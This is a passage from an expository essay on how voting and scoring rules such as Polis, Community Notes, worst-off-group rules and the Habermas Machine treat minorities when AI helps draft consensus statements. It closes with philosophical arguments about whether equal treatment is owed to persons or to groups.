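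The centrist François Bayrou had 47% approval in 2007, from voters across the political range. Two alternative scores, which average over many partitions, ranked him first, while the Polis score ranked him 11th. The candidate it ranked first had less approval than Bayrou, from voters who were more alike.

A popular candidate can rank this low because the Polis score multiplies the groups' approval rates. Suppose a candidate has 90% approval in one group and 4% in another of equal size. Its overall approval is 47%, but its score is 0.036. A candidate with 20% approval in each group scores higher, at 0.04.

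The clustering may have produced such a split, although Blair and colleagues do not test this. Votes on a candidate help form the groups that are then used to score that candidate. With only 12 candidates and voters almost evenly divided over Bayrou, votes on him could have pulled his supporters into one group and his opponents into another. In a Polis conversation with 100 statements, each statement would have less influence on the groups.

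In the 2002 survey, by contrast, the Polis score and one of the alternatives produced the same winner. All three scores also gave similar rankings in three smaller datasets with 60 to 82 voters each.

To study missing votes, Blair and colleagues deleted answers from both election surveys and compared each score's new ranking of the candidates with its ranking on the complete data. When they deleted answers at random, the Polis ranking became noticeably less reliable once fewer than half remained. When they imitated the way Polis distributes statements, the Polis ranking at low observation rates was negatively correlated with the complete one. The alternative scores remained stable. In the Polis datasets in PrefLib, a public library of voting data, the median share of votes observed is 15.5%.

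The surveys may exaggerate the danger at that rate because they have few candidates. A voter who answers 15% of 12 questions answers about two, while a Polis participant who sees 15% of 100 statements casts 15 votes. If the test applied Polis's seven-vote minimum to the thinned data, only about two of the 2,836 voters in 2007 would have had enough answers left to be clustered after random deletion down to 15%.

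Another of their checks avoids this problem by using a real Polis conversation with 371 statements. With Polis's own groups, Blair and colleagues reproduced its scores almost exactly. They then recomputed the groups from the same votes with nearly the same method, but clustered the final votes once, whereas Polis starts from its earlier clusters each time new votes arrive. Roughly 11% of statement pairs changed order, and one statement's score moved by 0.565 on a scale from 0 to 1.

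### An axis instead of groups

Community Notes on X needs no partition. Contributors rate a note as not helpful, somewhat helpful or helpful, and the algorithm codes these ratings as 0, 0.5 and 1, as *Community Notes by X* explains. It then models the rating that user $u$ gives to note $n$ as a sum of four terms:

$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n.$$

Here $\mu$ is a general level, $i_u$ is how generously the user rates, and $i_n$ is how helpful the note seems to people regardless of their viewpoint. The last term multiplies the user's position on an axis, $f_u$, by the note's slant along the same axis, $f_n$. It is positive when the two are on the same side of the axis and negative when they are on opposite sides. The algorithm estimates all these values from the ratings alone, so users don't have to state their politics. A note appears publicly if its $i_n$ is high enough.

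Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, describe this as separating ideology from a note's quality. They also point out that the model gives every rater equal influence once it has accounted for ideology.

Suppose 90 raters are at $f_u=1$ and 10 are at $f_u=-1$, with $\mu=0.5$ and $i_u=0$ for all of them. The 90 all find note P helpful and the 10 all find it unhelpful, so its average rating is 0.9. The model fits these ratings exactly with $i_n=0$ and $f_n=0.5$, which attributes P's popularity to slant. Note Q averages 0.8 on both sides, which gives $i_n=0.3$ and $f_n=0$. Q therefore ranks above P, even though P has the higher average.

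This result depends on where the axis has its zero, which the ratings alone don't determine. Adding a constant $c$ to everyone's $f_u$ and subtracting $c f_n$ from every note's $i_n$ leaves all the predicted ratings the same. Moving the zero to the average rater puts the 90 at 0.2 and the 10 at −1.8. Note P now has an $i_n$ of 0.4, while Q's is still 0.3, so P wins. Designers normally fix the zero by adding a penalty on large parameter values, and the form of that penalty affects whose approval counts as the middle ground.

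The peacebuilding project used a method adapted from Community Notes for its second shortlist. For a consensus statement, $i_n$ would be the approval that doesn't depend on viewpoint. But a model with a single axis can't represent a second disagreement. If 5% of people reject a statement for reasons unrelated to the axis, the model treats their objections much like scattered low ratings, even if they all object for the same reason.

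### Whether opinions form groups at all

Polis always returns at least two groups, even if opinions vary smoothly from one end of a range to the other. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, found such a smooth range in people's ratings of artworks. Most raters valued figurative works more highly, and no gap separated them from the 28% who leaned towards abstract ones. The share leaning towards abstract works was much smaller when other people rated the same artworks. Taste in art may differ from political opinion, but k-means would divide a smooth range of either into groups.

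Researchers can test groups inferred from preference data more directly, by checking how well the groups predict ratings that weren't used to form them. The clustering step in MaxMin-RLHF sorted simulated users perfectly, but its designers had created exactly two types of user. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) used ratings from real people. A language model read some of a person's past ratings and wrote a short description of the values behind them. Another model learned to predict ratings from such descriptions. The researchers then looked for the set of two, four or eight descriptions that best predicted everyone's ratings when each person was assigned the best-fitting one. Unlike Polis, this method works even if no two people have rated the same item.

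The number of groups needed depended on the topic. Two groups preserved 51% of the useful information in people's past ratings for a US opinion survey and 60% for judgments of toxic conversations. Eight groups did about as well as a separate description for each person. For judgments of hate speech and moral dilemmas, the groups preserved a significant but much smaller share, at least 20%. Sorensen and colleagues can't say whether their method missed better groups for those two topics or whether people's disagreements about them don't fall into a few groups.

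### How well traits predict opinions

Sorensen and colleagues also compared past ratings with demographic traits as predictors. Past ratings improved predictions in all four of their large datasets. Traits generally gave a small and statistically insignificant improvement, except in the US opinion survey, where political affiliation was highly predictive. Groups based on value descriptions also predicted ratings better than the best demographic division into a similar number of groups. The researchers included data from the Habermas Machine, but its 3,100 ratings from 259 people were too few for firm conclusions about consensus statements.

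A person's earlier answers may already provide most of the information that their traits would. Wang, Shan and Ku (*Necessary for What?*, 2026) gave language models eight of a survey respondent's earlier answers and asked them to predict other answers. Adding up to 15 demographic fields improved the predictions of individual answers only a little. Higashi also found that 10 to 20 judgments of faces, artworks or jokes were enough to predict some of a person's later judgments. The model's summary of a person's taste, however, did not capture traits such as age and gender.

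Past answers don't always help much to predict a person's preferences, though. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed PRISM, a public dataset in which people from many countries rated chatbot responses. A model with no information about the individual predicted which of two responses the person preferred 65.8% of the time. Adding demographics and experience with language models lowered accuracy by 0.55 percentage points. The best source of personal information, feedback from the person's other conversations, raised it by just 0.13 points, while a better model of what people like in general raised it by 1.11 points. The typical participant had only six conversations, too few to estimate individual tastes well.

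Groups can differ on average even when traits are weak predictors of individuals' views. In one of the two surveys they used, Wang and colleagues found 1,281 cases in which two demographic groups differed by at least 5 percentage points on a question and the difference was unlikely to be due to chance. Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of an equally large group approve a statement. Knowing a person's group raises the chance of guessing that person's vote correctly from 50% to 55%, and the trait explains only 1% of the variance in votes. If the approval rates were 80% and 20%, it would explain 36%.

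Studies of what people want from AI suggest that many trait effects are closer to the first case. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found that gender, education and cultural region were the traits most consistently related to people's wishes. For instance, people with a graduate degree were more likely to ask for truthfulness and less likely to ask for politeness, but the regression coefficients were only about 0.07 to 0.12. *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025) found that location, language and experience had no significant effect on whether people preferred chatbot answers revised to reduce harm.

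### Intersecting traits

An organiser who checks traits only one at a time can miss differences that appear when traits are combined. In *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024) measured how closely each group's most common judgment of whether a comment was offensive matched that of everyone outside the group. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. For comments on US cable news videos, Democrats scored 0.321 and women 0.415, but Democratic women scored only 0.085.

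The pattern did not hold in another dataset, of comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. There, Democratic women scored 0.334, higher than Democrats (0.287) or women (0.277). An organiser can't assume that a combination of traits that mattered in one debate will matter in another.

Interactions between traits can also explain a large share of the difference between subgroups when that difference is very small. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) measured how often people in the United States judged two AI models equally good. Interactions explained 7% of the variation between subgroups for age with politics, but about 41% for age with ethnicity and for politics with ethnicity. The largest interaction was only 2 percentage points.

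Each added trait also leaves fewer people in each group, as Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*. Chance then affects the lowest approval rate even more than it did with the 19 segments on Remesh. In a group of 10 with true approval of 50%, the typical sampling error is 16 percentage points.

### What a demographic group's approval rate can tell organisers

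Wu and Bodhwani recommend using traits to define a population and check results for it, without assuming that everyone who shares a trait shares a view. This supports the way Remesh reports approval by segment when members of the segment have voted. If 70% of the women who voted approve a set of guidelines, that figure describes them as a group, even though the other 30% did not approve.

The evidence gives much less support to inferring a group's views from its label. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) found that simulated respondents given only demographic details answered too much like others with the same traits. Giving the language model some of a real person's survey answers reduced the problem. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, models made different groups look too similar, and sometimes reversed the differences between them on questions about government and inequality.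 The errors were worst for religion and ethnic origin, traits that organisers of a deliberation may especially want to check.

Such errors may not show up in the overall figures. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group prefer an option, and a model predicts the reverse. The overall prediction of 50% is correct, but the worst-off-group rule would protect the wrong group.

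Defining groups by past answers instead of traits reduces participants' privacy. In the survey sample that Wang and colleagues studied, four demographic fields singled out 0.1% of respondents, the eight earlier answers singled out 18%, and both sets together singled out 90%.

Even when approval rates are accurate, the worst-off-group rule protects dissenters only if the groups line up with the sides of the disagreement. Grouping people by party in a US political debate, or by side in the Israeli-Palestinian dialogue, may meet this condition. If the groups are based on a trait that has little to do with the dispute, the people who object most are scattered across all of them. Every group's approval rate is then close to the overall rate, so the rule selects much the same statement as the utilitarian rule.

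## What happens to small minorities

Even when the groups match the sides of a dispute, a minority's treatment depends on whether the organisers count it as a group, whether it sits inside a larger group, or whether it is a single person. In the example of 100 participants, the ten members of C are a minority with their own group, and the five dissenters in A are a minority inside a larger one. To add a lone dissenter, suppose four of the five change their minds and score S2 at 0.7 like the rest of A, while the fifth still scores it at 0.1.

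The table gives the statement that each rule selects, with the minority's approval of it in brackets.

| Minority | Utilitarian | Worst-off participant | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, as a group of its own | S1 (0.3) | S3 (0.4) | S2 (0.6) |
| The five, inside A | S1 (0.9) | S3 (0.4) | S2 (0.1) |
| The five, as a group of their own | S1 (0.9) | S3 (0.4) | S3 (0.4) |
| One dissenter, inside A | S1 (0.9) | S3 (0.4) | S2 (0.1) |

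The worst-off-group rule gives C its best result and the hidden minorities their worst. The utilitarian rule suits the five only because they happen to like the same statement as the rest of A. If they had also scored S1 at 0.1, its average would have fallen from 0.72 to 0.68. That is still above S2's 0.66, so the rule would have chosen S1 even though they detested it.

Once the organisers count the five as a group, S2's lowest group score falls from 0.6 to 0.1 and S3 wins. This change protects one small minority but makes another, the members of C, worse off.

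A hidden minority has to be very large before it changes the result under the worst-off-group rule. If $k$ members of A score S2 at 0.1 and the others score it at 0.7, A's average is $0.7-0.01k$. S3 overtakes S2 only when that average drops below 0.4, which takes 31 of A's 60 members. In C, five of the ten members are enough. If they lowered their scores for S2 from 0.6 to 0.1, C's average would be 0.35 and S3 would win.

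The worst-off-group rule gives a lone dissenter little protection, even in a small group. If one member of C scored S2 at 0.1, C's average would fall only to 0.55, and S2 would still win. The result would change only under the worst-off-participant rule or if the dissenter were placed in a group of one.

### Influence per person

The difference between A and C comes from their sizes. Suppose a member of group $g$, which has $n_g$ members, lowers their score for a statement by $d$. If $g$ is the worst-off group, the statement's result falls by $d/n_g$. If another group is worst off, the result doesn't change unless $g$'s average drops below that group's.

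With yes-or-no votes, one member changing their vote moves the approval rate of a worst-off group of 10 by a tenth, and that of a worst-off group of 60 by a sixtieth. Under the utilitarian rule, each of the 100 participants always moves the result by a hundredth. Under the worst-off-participant rule, a change in the lowest score moves the result by the same amount until somebody else becomes the lowest scorer.

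Multiplying the groups' approval rates, which Polis does in smoothed form, spreads influence more widely. For S2, the unsmoothed rates are 0.65, 0.7 and 0.6. If a member of C changes their rating by one full point, the product changes by 0.65 × 0.7 / 10, or about 0.046. The same change by a member of B moves it by 0.013, and by a member of A, 0.007. Members of C still have the most influence, but every participant has some.

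The argument for giving C's members this extra influence is that they could hardly affect the outcome without it. Under the utilitarian rule, S1 would still have the highest average, 0.69, if all ten lowered their scores for it from 0.3 to 0. The organisers would then publish a statement in C's name that every member of C completely rejects. Konya and colleagues had a further reason in the Israeli-Palestinian dialogue, where they expected unequal turnout. The two sides mistrusted each other, so participants had to be able to check that the other side could not tilt the result in its favour.

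Critics can reply that the rule gives a few people a veto. When five members of C turn against S2, 5% of the participants cause a statement with an average of about 0.64 to be replaced by one with an average of 0.40. The problem is worse with smaller groups. *COVAriance-Induced Fairness Gap Penalty for Subgroup-Fair Clustering* (2026), which is about dividing data into clusters fairly, describes the extreme case, in which a subgroup with a single member can dominate a worst-case measure however good the overall result is. To prevent this, the paper multiplies each subgroup's gap by the subgroup's share of the data, so that one member out of $n$ contributes at most in proportion to $1/n$.

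In the running example, the same remedy would multiply each group's shortfall from full approval by its share of participants and choose the statement whose largest product is smallest. For S1 the largest product is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, from group B. For S2 it is 0.35 × 0.6 = 0.21, and for S3 it is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, both from group A. S1 wins, so group C can no longer veto a statement, but it is also no longer protected.

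Other compromises set a size below which a group gets no protection. *Maximum Weighted Loss Discrepancy* (2019) treats the choice of which groups to protect as a choice of weights. A designer can give full weight to a few named groups and none to any other, weight every subgroup by its size, or protect every group above a chosen size, named or not. The five dissenters could go unprotected under all three schemes.

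### Chance results in small groups

A small group can also look like the worst-off one by chance. Suppose there are 20 groups, each with votes from 10 people drawn from a larger population, and the true approval rate is 80% in every group. The chance that a given group has five or fewer approvers is 3.3%, so the chance that at least one of the 20 does is $1-0.967^{20}$, or about 49%. The average of the lowest rate is

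$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}P(X\ge k)^{20}\approx 0.55,$$

where $X$ is the number of approvers in one group. The worst-off-group rule would thus typically score the statement at about 55%, although no group's true approval is below 80%. With 100 voters in each group, the lowest rate would average about 72%.

This noise can change which statement wins. Suppose a rival statement has true approval of 70% in every group, and people's votes on the two statements are independent. If each statement is scored by its lowest approval rate across groups of 10, the rival ties with or beats the better statement about 26% of the time. If each is scored by overall approval from the same 200 votes, that happens about 1% of the time.

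*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) finds that common measures of the gaps between groups exaggerate them for the same reason, especially when some groups are small. The slides in *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) point out that this also makes different ways of grouping people hard to compare, because each has its own amount of exaggeration. They describe a correction for the variance between groups. If $V$ is the observed variance of the rates across $K$ groups and $\hat\sigma_k^2$ is the estimated sampling variance in group $k$, the corrected value is

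$$\max\Big(0,\ V-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\hat\sigma_k^2\Big).$$

In the example, chance alone produces a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 / 10 = 0.016, so the corrected variance is roughly zero. An organiser would learn that the groups probably don't differ much, but not what the lowest group's true rate is.

Smoothing and confidence bounds adjust each group's rate instead. The table compares them for a statement with 80% approval overall. The third column shows each group's rate after adding one approval and one disapproval, as Polis does. The fourth shows the rate after adding ten imaginary votes, 80% of them approvals. The last column gives the 95% Wilson confidence interval.

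| Votes in the group | Observed rate | Polis smoothing | Smoothing towards 80% | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 approve | 100% | 92% | 90% | 72% to 100% |
| 5 of 10 approve | 50% | 50% | 65% | 24% to 76% |
| 1 of 10 approves | 10% | 17% | 45% | 2% to 40% |
| 10 of 100 approve | 10% | 11% | 16% | 6% to 17% |

Polis smoothing doesn't help with this problem because it pulls every rate towards one half. The lowest of the 20 rates would average 54% after smoothing, slightly less than before. Smoothing towards the overall rate raises that average to 67%, but it understates opposition in small groups that really do object. If nine members of a group of ten reject a statement, the method estimates the group's approval at 45%, compared with 16% for a group of 100 with the same observed rate.

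Using the top of the confidence interval has a similar effect. A group then counts as opposed only if the evidence is strong, which it rarely is with ten people. If 5 of 10 people approve, the interval doesn't reach 80%, but an organiser who checks 20 groups should widen it to allow for 20 chances of an unusual result. A standard adjustment widens it to about 15% to 85%. Using the bottom of the interval instead protects small groups against false claims of support but disadvantages everyone else. Even ten unanimous supporters would then count as only 72% approval, so the smallest group would often decide the result merely because it is small.

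Minimum group sizes are simpler. With a minimum of 20, the rule would ignore C in the running example. S2 would still win because B also prefers it to S1, but C's opinion would have no effect. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* warns that dropping small groups can further marginalise already marginalised people. Organisers may still need a minimum to protect privacy. Konya and colleagues limited the demographic details they collected partly to keep participants anonymous.

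Organisers could reduce the noise without leaving anyone out by asking more members of a small group to vote on the shortlisted statements. Four times as many votes halve the typical sampling error. If the ten voters are the whole group, there is no sampling error. A rate of 50% then means that five of the ten members reject the statement, and smoothing that rate would hide a real objection. Unlike sampling error, errors in predicted approval remain even when the system has a score for every member.

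### Minority influence in the Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine has no rule that singles out the least satisfied group or participant, so any influence minorities have must come from other parts of the process. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of the machine with 5,734 people in the UK. The main evidence on minorities comes from 1,692 participants in 349 groups, typically of five people, who completed 1,047 rounds of deliberation. In each round, participants wrote their opinions, ranked the machine's draft statements, criticised the winning draft and ranked revised drafts.

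Participants also rated a position such as "Taxes are too high" on a seven-point scale before and after deliberating. In 803 rounds (77%), the group started with some disagreement about the position. The researchers defined the majority and minority by whether people's ratings were above or below neutral. On average, the minority made up 29% of a group.

To measure influence, the team used a language model to turn each opinion and statement into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They drew a line between the vectors for "agree" and "disagree" and calculated where each text fell along it. They then estimated how much weight the minority's opinions had in the group statement's position. For example, if the majority's opinions were at 0.8 and the minority's at 0.2, a statement at 0.63 would give the minority a weight of about 0.28.

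Minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements, in exact proportion to their numbers. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36, with a standard error of 0.03. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first statement appeals to the majority, the minority criticises it, and the revision moves towards the minority. Participants preferred the revised statements to the initial ones in about two-thirds of comparisons, so the shift didn't reduce general approval.

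The Schulze method gives minorities no extra votes, so their extra weight probably comes from the drafting model, which reads the critiques. If so, minorities gain influence by explaining their objections, and someone who writes a poor critique may gain less.

People's own views moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. The side that began larger grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, depending on the cohort, and the smaller side grew in 20% to 26%. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that seeing more majority-leaning statements caused the shift. In a separate comparison, outside raters found no significant difference between the machine's statements and those of human mediators in whether they included the minority view.

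These results provide little evidence about very small minorities. In a group of five, even a lone dissenter is 20% of the participants, whereas the dissenters in group A are 5%. The line from "agree" to "disagree" also misses other kinds of objection. A participant who supports a tax rise but rejects the majority's reasons for it counts as part of the majority. Positions on the line correlated at 0.64 with people's ratings, so they measure stance only roughly. Blair and Larson scored the machine's published statements for the least satisfied participant and got an egalitarian perplexity of 15.69, worse than any other method they tried on the same questions. They caution that this may be because a different language model wrote the statements.

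Chooi and colleagues object that a minority weight of 0.36 is an average, so it guarantees nothing in a particular deliberation. They imagine a language model that writes 99 neutral statements and one statement that insults a minority. Under the Schulze method, the number of near-identical candidates doesn't affect the result. If voters see the neutral statements as interchangeable, the insult wins if even a slight majority prefers it.

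Approval scores can prevent that result. Suppose 51 people score the insulting statement at 0.6 and the neutral ones at 0.5, while the 49 people it insults score it at 0 and the neutral ones at 0.5. The insulting statement wins the ranked vote by 51 to 49, but its average approval is 0.31, against 0.5 for the neutral statements. The utilitarian rule and both egalitarian rules would reject it, whether or not the 49 formed a group. Chooi and colleagues instead propose giving coalitions a right to block statements, which requires only rankings.

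In their later essay, Tessler and colleagues accept that designers could change the voting rule to amplify minority voices. They also suggest scaling up the machine by dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of 10, writing a statement for each table, and then looking for agreement among clusters of tables. If 5% of the residents held a view and seating were random, about 60 tables would have nobody who held it, and most of the others would have only one person who did. If the table statements left out lone objections, a view shared by 50 people could disappear before the later stages. Seating some like-minded people together would reduce this risk, but the organisers would have to know who they were.

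### Minority opinions in AI summaries

A minority can also lose out earlier, when a language model writes the drafts. Studies of AI summaries offer some evidence of what language models leave out, though a summary only reports what people think and doesn't need their endorsement, as a consensus statement does.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on opinions from people in the US. The researchers first asked 4,500 people to write an opinion and judge how well a summary represented it. The researchers used most of these judgments to train a small model that rates, from 0 to 1, how well a summary represents a given opinion. They then collected 1,000 opinions each for questions on tariffs and on how AI changes people's lives, and compared the scores for minority opinions with those for other opinions.

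They defined minorities in two ways. They asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the US. To find minorities hidden inside larger groups, they searched for texts with unusual content among people who took the same side or discussed the same theme. As a check, they also picked opinions at random.

| Opinions compared with the rest | Tariffs | AI and people's lives |
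|---|---|---|
| Writers who said they were in a minority | Up to 0.08 lower | About 0.02 lower |
| Texts with unusual content | 0.03 lower | 0.04 lower |

For randomly chosen opinions, the difference was only 0.001 to 0.002, so the gaps in the table are unlikely to come from comparing a small set with a large one. The gaps are also not trivial, since the best and worst of the 18 models differed by only 0.07 in their overall scores, which averaged four measures of quality. However, the scoring model's ratings correlated with people's at only about 0.48, and the model may be less accurate for unusual opinions. Some of the gap could therefore come from the scoring rather than the summaries.

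Fewer than 10% of the people who either felt they were in a minority or wrote unusual arguments did both. Someone who was unsure about tariffs might report being in a minority while writing much the same as other people. Another participant made the rare argument that tariffs help to restart conversations about race, but didn't feel their view was unusual. Organisers who ask people whether they hold a minority view would therefore miss most of those whose arguments are uncommon.

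Automatic checks can miss these omissions too. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) cites earlier evidence that a summary can suppress minority views while remaining close in meaning to its sources. If 95 of 100 comments make the same point, leaving out the other five barely changes the summary's overall similarity to the comments.

How much space a minority deserves in a summary is disputed. In one of its tests, *WARP* (2026) instructs a language model to judge summaries by how accurately they convey the share of people who hold each view. By this standard, giving equal weight to a 10% minority and a 70% majority is misleading. The standard makes sense for a report on public opinion, but a consensus statement needs a different one, because 10% of people may accept the text only if it includes a clause that matters greatly to them, and the other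 90% may not object to that clause.

Minorities can also disappear when language models replace participants. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) took 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle and created a language-model agent for each participant, starting with that person's answer from before the discussion. Among the 45 groups where every human had spoken, 51.1% of the human groups ended in full agreement, compared with 85.2% of the agent groups in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode.

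When Shao reworded the puzzle so that the model couldn't rely on the well-known solution, the reasoning agents agreed in 98.7% of groups, but 74% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer. Testing consensus rules on such agents could therefore miss dissenters who would remain in a human group. Whether agents converge too much or too little may depend on the task, however, since Shao also reports that agents converged too little on a subjective question.

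## Whether claims to equal treatment belong to persons or to groups

In the example of 100 participants, the worst-off-group rule selects S2, which the ten members of C like best but the five dissenters in A score at 0.1. Whether this is fair depends on whether organisers owe equal treatment to each participant or to each group.

Philosophers and economists usually look for unfair inequality between individuals, as Eyal (2018) observes in *Inequality in Political Philosophy and in Epidemiology*. But in public health, at least in the UK, "inequality" usually means differences between social groups, according to *Social justice, epidemiology and health inequalities*.

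### The argument for persons

The case for comparing individuals has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Only persons bear the burdens of a decision.
2. A group's average can hide a member whom the decision serves badly.
3. A standard of equal treatment should take account of every person's burden.
4. Organisers should therefore judge equality person by person.

Contractualism, the moral theory of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, supports the third premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that the theory tests a moral principle by whether anyone could reasonably reject it. Each person objects on their own behalf, not a group's, and objections are compared one at a time, so many small complaints can't add up to outweigh a large one. I can't reasonably reject a principle if every alternative would burden someone else more than the principle burdens me.

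This sounds like the worst-off-participant rule, but the two can lead to different choices, depending on how we measure a burden. Suppose a person's burden is the approval they lose when the system chooses one statement over another. The table compares the largest such loss for each pair of statements in the example.

| Pair | Largest loss if the first is chosen | Largest loss if the second is chosen | Favoured |
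|---|---|---|---|
| S1 or S2 | 0.3 (members of C) | 0.8 (the five) | S1 |
| S1 or S3 | 0.1 (members of C) | 0.5 (everyone in A) | S1 |
| S2 or S3 | 0.3 (the five) | 0.3 (the rest of A, and B) | Tie |

S1 wins both comparisons, so this method selects the same statement as the utilitarian rule without adding up people's approval. If a person's burden is instead their low level of approval, S3 wins, as it does under the worst-off-participant rule. In *Justifiability to each person*, Parfit (2003) criticises Scanlon's restriction to single individuals partly because it deals badly with people who start from unequal levels. For example, the members of C are the least satisfied under S1 but have little to gain from S3, so comparing losses takes no account of how dissatisfied they already are.

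Scanlon also sets aside personal tastes and asks what reasons people in a given position would generally have. By that standard, a participant who dislikes a statement's tone has a weaker objection than one who could lose their home under the policy. Predicted approval doesn't distinguish between these objections if both participants score the statement at 0.1.

### Testing the premises

Defenders of group comparisons can accept the first premise. A 2014 draft of Eyal's article notes that both sides of the debate think groups matter morally only because of their effects on individuals. Lyon (2022), in *Can social groups be units of normative concern?*, agrees that only persons ultimately matter, but argues that a particular judgment can still be about a group. Changing a group's position in society affects people who can't yet be identified, including some not yet born. For instance, a consensus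 statement on the language of teaching in schools could affect a linguistic minority's future children, who are not among today's participants.

The second premise is arithmetic, as the five dissenters illustrate. But a list of individual scores can also hide whether the people with low scores belong to the same group. Suppose 20 of 100 participants score a statement at 0.2 and the rest score it at 0.8. The list is the same whether the 20 have nothing in common or are the only members of one religion taking part. The average, the minimum and leximin give the same results in both cases because they use only the scores. Anyone who thinks the second case needs an explanation has to know who belongs to which group.

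The third premise also allows attention to groups, because a person can object to how a principle treats their group. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a principle that assigns burdens by race and another that assigns the same burdens at random. A person burdened under the first principle can object that it fails to respect them, even though they would bear the same burden if they had lost the random draw. This is an individual's objection, but they could not state it without mentioning race.

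So the premises support checking how each person fares, but they don't show that organisers should stop there. The word "equality" also needs care because, as Temkin (2001) points out in *Inequality*, maximising the position of the worst off can permit large increases in inequality. If one statement gives every party 0.40, and another gives one party 0.41 and everyone else 0.95, both egalitarian rules pick the second. They give priority to the least satisfied party but can leave the scores far apart.

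### The argument from social structure

The political theorist Iris Marion Young defends comparing groups in *Equality of Whom?* (2001). She is concerned with structural inequality, in which some people's social positions limit their freedom and material well-being relative to people whose positions give them more options.

In *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, a chapter of *Inclusion and Democracy*, Young borrows an image of a birdcage from the philosopher Marilyn Frye. The way the wires connect explains why the bird can't fly away, and no single wire does.

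Young's main example comes from Susan Okin's work on the family. Women do most of the unpaid care for children, while good jobs are designed for workers who are available full-time all year. Many women therefore have interrupted careers and lower pay, depend on a partner's earnings, and risk poverty if the couple separates. Each of these steps could look like a choice or bad luck in one woman's life. Comparing women with men reveals the pattern, and explaining how the steps reinforce one another shows why it is unjust.

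The causal account is essential because a gap between groups can be a coincidence. Lyon imagines a society where people with surnames from A to M happen to be richer than those with surnames from N to Z. The poor have a complaint as poor individuals, not as members of a surname group. For Lyon, a gap between groups matters when group membership helps to cause it and people acting together could change the cause.

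The legal scholar Owen Fiss applies similar reasoning to the US Constitution. Young's *Status Inequality and Social Groups* describes his view that the guarantee of equal protection forbids practices that harm a group's status. Applied to consensus statements, this view would focus attention on what the text says. A statement that calls immigrants a burden could lower the standing of all immigrants, including those who took no part in the deliberation and any participant who approved the statement.

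Eyal replies in a draft paper that gaps between groups are often useful signs of injustice but are not unfair in themselves. For example, Japanese-American women live longer than European-American women, but not because they oppress European-American women. A group's average is also a poor guide to a given member's prospects. Black children in the US die at a higher rate than white children, but Eyal argues that a Black child with millionaire parents is usually safer than most white children.

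Lyon answers cases like the last one by arguing that a person can have advantages and still suffer an injustice as a member of a group. For example, a rich Black banker may be unable to get a taxi to stop. Group membership is then one cause of disadvantage among several, and removing that cause would help even members who are well off in other ways. This answers the objection that privileged members make group comparisons meaningless, but it doesn't show that every member is worse off overall.

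### Rawls's representative positions

*Young, Gilbert, and Social Groups* argues that Young's way of deciding what counts as a group produces arbitrary and inconsistent categories. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, faces a similar problem because he judges a society's main institutions from the standpoint of representative positions, not named individuals. The list of possible positions is endless. Farmers, for example, include dairy farmers, wheat farmers and farmers with large holdings.

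Rawls keeps the list short by choosing "starting places", the positions that shape people's lives from birth. Most people have two that matter: equal citizenship and a place in the distribution of income and wealth. Sex, race and culture also count if people's basic rights depend on them. Narrower interests can't block a policy that benefits equal citizens or the least advantaged, so free trade that does so is justified even when workers in one industry lose by it for a time.

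Rawls admits that any way of identifying the least advantaged group will be somewhat arbitrary. The group could consist of everyone with no more income and wealth than an unskilled worker, or of everyone with less than half the median. The second definition doesn't refer to social position. Applied to approval scores, it picks out the ten members of C under S1, the five dissenters under S2 and nobody under S3. A group defined this way can therefore consist of exactly the five people whom group A's average hides. Defining a group this way is more like averaging the lowest 20% of scores than like dividing participants by nationality.

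Rawls would not apply the definition to approval, however. He compares people's shares of primary goods, such as rights, opportunities, income and wealth, because citizens can agree on a public measure of these. He deliberately leaves out how satisfied people are with what they have. His reasons for using representative groups therefore don't apply to groups with low approval of a text.

### A parallel dispute about health

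Public health researchers have argued over the same choice. In 1999, Christopher Murray, Emmanuela Gakidou and Julio Frenk proposed measuring health inequality across individuals without first sorting them by class or education. They objected that comparing social groups assumes in advance what causes ill health and hides variation within each group. Braveman, Krieger and Lynch (2000) responded in *Health inequalities and social inequalities in health*, which includes a reply from Murray and colleagues.

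Inequality can appear to rise or fall depending on whether it is measured between groups or between individuals. *Utility and limitations of measures of health inequities* notes that the Black report found a steadily widening gap in mortality between social classes in England and Wales from 1955 to 1972. Le Grand and Rabin measured variation in individual lifespans without regard to class and concluded that inequality in Britain had fallen over the same period.

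Both findings can be true. For a simple measure of inequality, the variance, the total splits into a part within groups and a part between them:

$$\sigma^2=\sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\,\sigma_g^2+\sum_g\frac{n_g}{n}\,(\mu_g-\mu)^2.$$

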